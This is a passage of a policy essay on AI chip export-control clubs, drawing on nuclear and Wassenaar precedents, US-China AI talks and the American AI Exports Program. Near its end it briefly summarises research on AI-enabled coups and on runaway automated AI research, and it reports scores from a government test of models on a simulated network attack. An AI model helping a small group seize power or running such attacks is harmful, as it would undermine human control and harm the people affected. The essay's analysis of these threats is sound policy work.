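With a vote, Japan might have stopped the rules that favour American cloud companies over Japanese ones. Votes also affect a club's purpose, because members that decide by consensus can hardly direct their controls at one another. A chip club could consist of the United States and its close allies, as COCOM did. It could also include a wider circle of partners, as Pax Silica does, or China.

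### Why Moscow joined the nuclear suppliers

The Soviet Union took part in the first London meetings of nuclear suppliers in 1975, while it was the main target of COCOM's embargo. It most likely did so because the new rules required it to give up little and restrained countries it worried about.

One of these was China, which Moscow had once helped. In 1957 Moscow promised China a sample atomic bomb, but it withdrew the offer in 1959 as the two governments fell out. China tested its own bomb in 1964, and by 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. The other was West Germany, which had no bomb but was becoming a major nuclear exporter. In June 1975 it agreed to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology as well as reactors.

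The Soviet Union generally made its Eastern European customers return spent reactor fuel so that they could not extract plutonium from it. The riskiest sales of the time were therefore mostly Western. Common rules would push French and West German companies towards similar caution, and the Soviet Union had few sensitive exports to give up.

The rules also did not affect either superpower's arsenal, because they required safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States could keep denying the Soviet Union computers through COCOM while the two governments jointly restricted exports of reprocessing plants, because the two clubs dealt with different goods and different buyers. This account is partly inferred from Soviet interests, and the easing of superpower rivalry that Gheorghe emphasises probably helped too.

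### Russia's veto in Wassenaar

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have restricted many exports to it, so any item they add to the common list is one more thing that Russia may be unable to buy. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, written in late 2024, Moscow values its membership as a mark of international status and as a way to veto proposals that could harm its interests. The other members have no procedure for expelling Russia. Removing it would require a unanimous decision, including Russia's own vote.

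A single hostile member does far more damage under consensus than a large membership does. Suppose that each of 42 governments has an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal. The chance that they all accept is

0.99⁴² ≈ 66 per cent

but if one of them has only a 10 per cent chance of accepting, it falls to

0.99⁴¹ × 0.1 ≈ 7 per cent

The numbers are invented, and real governments influence one another, but the example shows why reformers want to remove one member rather than shrink the whole arrangement.

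Members can tolerate a veto more easily when the technology changes slowly. The basic centrifuge hardly changed for decades, so an old entry on the nuclear list still covered it. But adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold in that time. A hostile member could also refuse to raise a control threshold after ordinary office machines had begun to exceed it.

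The deadlock is partial, since members still revised entries for lasers and cameras in 2025. It has mainly affected new and strategically important technologies, which are the ones a chip club would care about.

"Wassenaar minus one" refers to various plans to carry on without Russia, an idea American and European officials discussed in January 2024. Expelling Russia is nearly impossible, and trying might drive out other members, leaving what CSIS calls a "minus several" arrangement. A new organisation would avoid the veto, but many countries base their domestic law on the existing lists, and European governments feared that controls openly aimed at China would damage their trade.

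Governments have adopted similar controls one by one. France restricted exports of quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology in February 2024, and other countries, including Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, introduced or expanded their own controls that year. By late 2024, eleven countries qualified for at least part of an American licence exception that covers 24 technologies and is meant for states with equivalent controls. Nine were European, and the others were Japan and Australia. South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, did not qualify, and neither did Taiwan.

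National controls leave gaps when they do not match. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed out that a company could move an item freely from an EU country that controls it to one that may not control it, and export it from there. The Commission closed part of this gap in September 2025 by adding quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other items to the common EU list without waiting for agreement in Wassenaar.

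### What allies can and cannot match

A club of close allies would not face a Russian or Chinese veto, but its members would need laws that let them carry out what they agreed. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, compared these laws in early 2025.

| Power | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| License a listed item | Yes | Yes, even if none of the four clubs lists it |
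| License sales to a named company | Yes, including Huawei | The EU has to use sanctions law; Japan can act only over weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| License unlisted items because of their use | Yes, including for making advanced chips in China | Mostly for weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Restrict its citizens' services | Yes, including support for advanced chipmaking in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
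| License goods made abroad with its technology | Yes | No real equivalent |

The last row matters most for a club that wants to prevent evasion. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a later World Bank analysis. The companies broke no law, because Japan had no power over goods made abroad with Japanese technology. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could in principle do the same with a controlled component.

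The gap in the treatment of services also has commercial effects. Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, told the Senate in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies could still supply China with items and services that their American competitors could not. This is undercutting, though it breaks no agreement. Some allies have other laws that partly fill the gap. South Korea has used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies taking technology to China, and Taiwan restricts its citizens and firms from helping Chinese chipmakers.

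However, a lack of legal power only partly explains why allies have moved slowly. The Dutch introduced their 2023 controls under an EU provision that lets member states act on public security grounds, and Japan required export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a law from 1949. Both governments could have acted earlier if they had wanted to.

Delays by Japan and the Netherlands weakened the policy. Both governments announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese controls began only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose to $5 billion in June and July 2023, from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan. These figures also give some idea of how much business the two governments were being asked to risk.

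Washington has partly replaced persuasion with its own law. In December 2024 it claimed power over foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American chip, and it counts a chip made with American machines as American. Allen and Goldston conclude that this definition covers effectively every chip in the world. The same rules also restricted memory made in South Korea, but offered a possible exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls. This gives an ally some incentive to join a club, but only because Washington would otherwise require American licenses for its exports.

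An allied club would exclude China whatever China did, because the members would be trying to contain a rival. Terrorists and smaller hostile states would also lose access, but the club's success would depend mainly on how well it held China back. This design is the closest to COCOM, but its target is richer than COCOM's was.

### China as an outside supplier

China is both the target of such a club and the main producer that would remain outside it. So far it has sold few AI chips abroad, and Huawei cannot even meet demand at home.

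Even small exports could undermine nonproliferation, though. If Huawei sold a tenth of its 2026 output abroad, it would export about 88,000 H100-equivalents. That would barely affect the American lead in a world with around 20 million H100-equivalents. But it would be enough for more than 110 clusters of the size at which the American limit on rented chips takes effect, and some of those clusters could go to governments that the United States had refused. An allied club can therefore protect a lead over China for some time without China's help, but it will find it harder to keep moderate amounts of compute from everyone else.

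President Trump said in November 2026 that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none, but that "China makes chips too" and would make its own if it could not buy them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is "probably many years behind". Both remarks can be true if China is slowly becoming a supplier.

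Beijing can also retaliate by restricting materials the chip industry needs. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 in response to American chip controls. In October 2025 it widened its licensing of rare earths and claimed authority over some foreign goods made with them.

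Most of the harshest measures are now on hold. China has suspended the mineral ban until 27 January 2027 and the October rare-earth rules until 10 January, when the trade truce with Washington also ends. But the China specialist Bonnie Glaser explains in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need ordinary licences and still may not sell to the American military. In September the White House was still asking for rare-earth shipments to "return to appropriate levels".

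Beijing can bring the measures back simply by letting the suspensions lapse. China's commerce ministry claims that the November rule on rented chips broke an understanding between the two presidents, and has threatened countermeasures. China could also single out one member of a club, as it did the United States in 2024. Its ambassador in The Hague warned that Dutch cooperation with American controls would "not be without consequences". To hold together, a club would probably need to compensate any member that China punished, and no such arrangement exists for chips.

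### A wider circle of partners

A wider club could help with enforcement. CSIS reports that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. An allied club can refuse to ship chips to China, but it cannot easily stop a dealer in a country with weak oversight from sending them there. In 2024, Japan's trade ministry proposed working on this problem with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, none of which belongs to Wassenaar.

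Pax Silica already includes Singapore, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which mainly import advanced AI chips. Importers would be useful members if the club ever took votes. Scarcity and high prices would hurt them, so they would have good reason to oppose limits that served only the sellers, and a restriction they accepted would be easier to defend as a safety measure. But importers that trade heavily with China would resist many controls aimed at it, so the members would probably agree on less than a few close allies could.

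China is outside Pax Silica, as are Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and other countries, most of which are customers rather than rivals. If countries had to join to get chips, the club would reward political alignment more than safe conduct, and a careful developer in Brazil could be worse off than a careless one in a member state. At present, membership does not guarantee easier access to chips, since the American licence requirement applies to Singapore even though it is a member.

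### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the United States and China have concerned AI models, accidents and military decisions. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said "the two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state actors from obtaining powerful models (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Such a protocol would serve nonproliferation in a narrow sense. Bessent also said the Chinese were willing to talk only because the United States was ahead, and that Washington would put its own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world" (AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*).

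Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, and the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of national security incidents. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said export controls had not been on the agenda when they discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

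Later that week Trump and Xi confirmed both ideas in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical apart from Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". Both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push* reports that in mid-November the channel was still not working and officials were planning further talks on safeguards against misuse.

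The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. The next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

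None of these agreements limits the supply of chips to any third country. The planned protocol on non-state actors concerns access to finished models, and even a strict version would leave Brazil or Saudi Arabia free to buy as many chips as their suppliers would sell them. The two governments have not agreed on a control list or promised to respect each other's refusals. Washington tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, after months of pressure from Bessent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, is therefore also one of the main advocates of restricting its access to chips.

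The two governments still recognise a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Their presidents met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. They agreed only to keep talking, so this is weak evidence against Gheorghe's forecast that great-power rivalry will undermine nuclear supply controls.

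### Whom a joint agreement would restrain

A chip agreement between the United States and China would exclude almost every other country. Today a government that cannot get American chips can at least ask Huawei. If the United States and China each honored the other's refusals, that government would have no comparable supplier.

A bilateral chip deal would keep chips from a reckless buyer better than any allied club could, because it would include the main outside supplier. But the same deal could keep India, Brazil or the European Union permanently dependent on two powers that went on building whatever they liked. If it placed no limits on those two powers, it would come closest to a joint cartel of the leaders, even if both sincerely feared terrorists.

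China has reasons to refuse to join a club. It objects to exclusive groupings and presents itself as a friend of developing countries, which would be hard to reconcile with helping the United States ration the chips those countries receive. Since China exports few chips, it would lose little revenue at first, but it would give up part of a market that Huawei may want later. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

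In the 1970s the United States could ask the Soviet Union to help control exports of reprocessing plants because it was not trying to keep the Soviets from having them. With chips, the United States would be asking China to police exports of the kind of product it refuses to sell to China. Keeping the most powerful AI models from criminals and terrorists is a more promising subject for cooperation, because neither government wants these groups to have the models and neither would lose much by denying them access.

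## What the excluded receive, and whether restrictions end

Countries left out of a chip club would want to know what they would get in return and when the restrictions would end. The founders of the nuclear order answered both questions, and most of the world accepted their answers, though many of those countries have complained about the results.

### A promise of technology and a promise of disarmament

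States that give up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty get two promises in return. In Article IV, the parties recognise an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and agree to share equipment, materials and knowledge. In Article VI, they agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, which mainly concerns the five recognised nuclear powers. Buyers qualify for supply by accepting IAEA safeguards.

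The suppliers later added conditions of their own, including a 1992 requirement for safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. In 2011 they agreed on criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which normally require a buyer to accept stricter inspections that the treaty leaves voluntary. Iran and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which includes most developing countries, complain that exporters have narrowed a treaty right in meetings where the buyers had no vote. The suppliers answer that Article IV covers only peaceful uses and doesn't oblige anyone to sell a particular plant, and that trade would shrink if sellers could not trust their customers. I think most lawyers would agree that the suppliers have the stronger legal argument, but a buyer that has kept every promise can still find that nobody will sell it an enrichment plant.

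The treaty's first term was 25 years, so in 1995 the parties had to decide whether to renew it for a fixed period or for good. They extended it indefinitely, without a vote. They also called for a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and endorsed full safeguards as a condition of new supply. The buyers thereby accepted a rule that the suppliers had already made without them. In 2008 the suppliers waived that rule for India, which had never signed the treaty.

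The world's nuclear arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, though the end of the Cold War probably contributed more to this than Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The test ban has never entered into force. When the states without weapons agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, they gave up the chance to withhold renewal until the nuclear powers did more. Countries bargaining with a chip club might therefore prefer a fixed term.

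### What the equivalent would be for compute

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would, like the IAEA, both check safeguards and spread the technology's benefits. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* also includes benefit-sharing. The value of a promise to share benefits depends on what outsiders actually receive.

| What an outsider receives | What it could do without the supplier | What the supplier could still do |
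|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns, under inspection | Train and run its own models, within the size of its cluster | Refuse replacements, or disable chips that have a remote shut-off |
| Rented computing capacity | Keep any models it has trained and downloaded | End the service |
| Access to a finished model | Keep the answers it already has | Change or withdraw the model |
| A share of the income | Buy whatever is on sale | Stop paying |

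Of the American rules, the Diffusion Rule came closest to inspected supply, though it never took effect. Lennart Heim of RAND explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that it capped ordinary licensed exports to each country in the middle tier at roughly 50,000 H100s. A company that wanted to build something bigger could apply to become a "verified end user", which required it to account for its chips twice a year, allow inspections and protect model weights from theft. A cloud company from a favoured country needed one approval to build around the world, while an Emirati company needed a new one for each country. The terms were unequal, but they were public and buyers could try to meet them.

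Buyers now get large supplies through individual deals. In November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The deal sets rules for physical and remote access and for checking customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. Qatar therefore gets some chips of its own under a form of inspection carried out by the supplier's government.

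Money has mostly flowed to the supplier. The department links the Qatari deal to a 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes investment in the United States. Fudan University's analysts report that the United Arab Emirates committed about $1.4 trillion to American energy and AI projects over a decade and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. In 2025 the United States approved chip exports to two Saudi and Emirati companies equivalent to at most 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Emirates may well profit from its investments, but they are not a share of the leaders' income.

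Access to models is the easiest benefit to provide and to withdraw. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that when Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models in June 2026, users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that nearly all states can aim to run models on their own machines and control their own data, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They recommend combining negotiated guarantees of access with open-weight models and computing capacity shared by several countries.

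Buyers of nuclear fuel have faced the same problem. After a 1978 American law made full safeguards a condition of supply, Washington stopped sending fuel to India's Tarapur power station, despite a contract that ran until 1993. France took over the supply in 1982. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for states that lose their supply through no fault of their own. An international body could hold a reserve of computing capacity for the same purpose, although chips, unlike uranium, would need replacing every few years.

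### The American AI Exports Program

The most organised offer to outsiders in 2026 is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies put together packages for foreign buyers, and the US government promotes the ones it selects. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each standing consortium to offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and to have an American company as its leader.

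The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, the same day BIS released its rule on rented chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will present the packages to foreign customers as a "menu", and that chosen packages get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. From 30 November, companies could also apply to supply a single deal without offering every layer.

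A buyer could get a working system sooner and perhaps a cheaper loan, but selection guarantees neither financing nor an export licence. The programme has no equivalent of the nuclear suppliers' published conditions of sale.

The rules also favour American suppliers within each package. The department presumes that hardware meets its American-content test if at least 51 per cent of its value is American. Americans must generally own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the models, with looser terms for open-weight ones. A foreign company can provide the models or most of the hardware only by special exception, and only in its home country. An Indian developer might therefore supply the model for a package sold in India, but not for one sold in Indonesia. Export-promotion agencies everywhere favour their own companies, so this is weak evidence of a cartel, but the rules do stop a foreign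 challenger from using the programme to grow abroad.

Some of the programme's supporters see dependence as an advantage. The Institute for Progress (IFP) advised the department to include data centres that American companies operate, and ideally to give them priority in countries that are not close allies. Besides the safety benefit of being able to cut customers off, IFP argues that subscriptions "align commercial success with long-term dependence on American infrastructure". It recognises that many governments fear this dependence, and suggests building data centres inside the buyer's country, encrypting data while the chips process it, and supplying tools for testing the models. These measures would protect a buyer's data and help it choose a model, but the operator could still end the service.

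IFP names Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia as places where the programme should concentrate its resources. Brazil and Indonesia are also among the five countries where BIS now requires licences for advanced chips but exempts American owners, so a Brazilian firm may find it easier to rent from an American cloud company than to build its own cluster. Both policies encourage buyers to rent, whether or not officials planned it.

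In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) propose giving buyers more say when Washington takes the lead. A foreign government would describe what it needs, several American companies would bid, and that government would choose among them. It would then not depend on a single company, but it would still depend on the United States. Winter-Levy and Tawil also want officials to favour uses that are "sticky" enough to make switching costly.

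Buyers have another possible supplier in China. Alibaba and Huawei market "AI in a box", a bundle of Chinese chips, cloud services and trained models, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025). India got better terms for its reactors in the 1950s by playing suppliers against one another, and Indonesia could try the same with AI. For now, Huawei's shortage of chips limits the leverage Indonesia would gain.

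### How controls have ended

Dependence would matter less if the controls were temporary. The older clubs have lifted restrictions in several ways.

| Reason for lifting a control | Examples |
|---|---|
| Buyers can get the item elsewhere | The United States, for large drones under the MTCR |
| Members review the list regularly | COCOM and Wassenaar |
| The limit rises with the technology | The American and Japanese supercomputer controls; Wassenaar's limits on computers |
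| The control expires unless members renew it | Wassenaar, for mass-market encryption |
| The buyer changes its conduct or allegiance | COCOM, for Hungary in 1992; the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the MTCR, for Argentina, Brazil and South Africa |
| The threat passes | COCOM, dissolved in 1994 |

The nuclear and missile groups have no end date, and the MTCR's main limits on range and payload have been in place since 1987. Members decide by consensus, which makes controls hard to remove as well as to add. The United States wanted looser rules for large, slow drones, partly because Chinese companies were already selling such drones, but the MTCR's members could not agree. In 2020 the United States began applying a looser interpretation on its own.

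When a control has an expiry date, a single veto can end it instead of preserving it. In 1998 Wassenaar's members set their remaining limit on mass-market encryption to expire after two years unless they all agreed to renew it, and they dropped it in 2000. In the earlier example, 42 governments that are each 99 per cent likely to agree reach unanimity about 66 per cent of the time. That is their chance of lifting a control that has no expiry date, or of renewing one that does. Five renewals in a row would succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. Excluded countries would like those odds, but they are far too low for a control on something truly dangerous.

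Thresholds that rise with technology help ordinary buyers more than challengers. Suppose a club always let outsiders have a tenth as much compute as the leader, and the leader's compute doubled every seven months. Outsiders would get better chips every year, but they would always reach each level of compute about 23 months after the leader (7 × log₂ 10).

Lifting controls because of foreign availability mostly rewards countries that can build a substitute or buy one from an outside supplier. China might eventually get some chip controls lifted by building substitutes. A poorer country without engineers like Huawei's would have to wait for China to sell it chips.

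### Whether a lead could become permanent

Most of these endings favour outsiders who wait, because technology spreads and threats pass. AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. Once AI systems can do most AI research, a developer with more chips can run more automated researchers to improve the software those chips run.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's main condition for accelerating progress is that each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. They think the evidence leans towards this condition being met, but they are very uncertain. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Davidson argues that accelerating growth could let a leading country pull away from all the others without attacking any of them.

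To see why acceleration matters, suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly a year later, and the leader's first doubling of capability takes a year.

| Time each doubling takes | Leader's advantage after one doubling | After four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the previous one | 2 times | 4.1 times |
| The same as the previous one | 2 times | 2 times |
| A third longer than the previous one | 2 times | 1.3 times |

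In the accelerating case, the leader's advantage grows to about 20-fold after eight doublings, even though the follower is still only a year behind. No real process could accelerate like this forever, but a few years of it might be enough to give the leader a decisive military advantage.

The same concentration could be dangerous inside the leading states. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power, because it would need fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate. They see exclusive access to the most capable systems as one of the main risks. A club that left fewer independent developers could add to that risk while reducing the danger from reckless outsiders.

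One precedent for expecting AI leads to erode is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, by the British and American governments. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski call the remaining gap real but narrowing.

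That evidence bears more on China than on Brazil. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of frontier computing power, and the cost of training a leading model has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Brazil can run Kimi K3 on its own machines but could not have trained it, and it would lose this source of new models if Chinese developers stopped publishing them. An American lead could therefore erode while most of the world still depended on two countries.

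Anyone who expects a few powers to rule permanently must assume that AI can do most of the research, that returns don't diminish quickly, and that rivals can't steal or copy the results fast enough. The leaders would also have to turn better software into military and economic power before others could stop them, perhaps by sabotage or by withholding minerals. Anyone who expects the lead to erode must assume that ideas and model weights keep leaking, and that adding automated researchers can't remove some limits on research, such as the time experiments take. A shortage of chips for experiments would also slow the leader, but it would make the club's control over chips more valuable.

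If outsiders stay a year behind while each year brings more progress than the last, the gap in capabilities will widen even if no one tightens the controls. The lag in months is therefore not enough to show how far behind they are.
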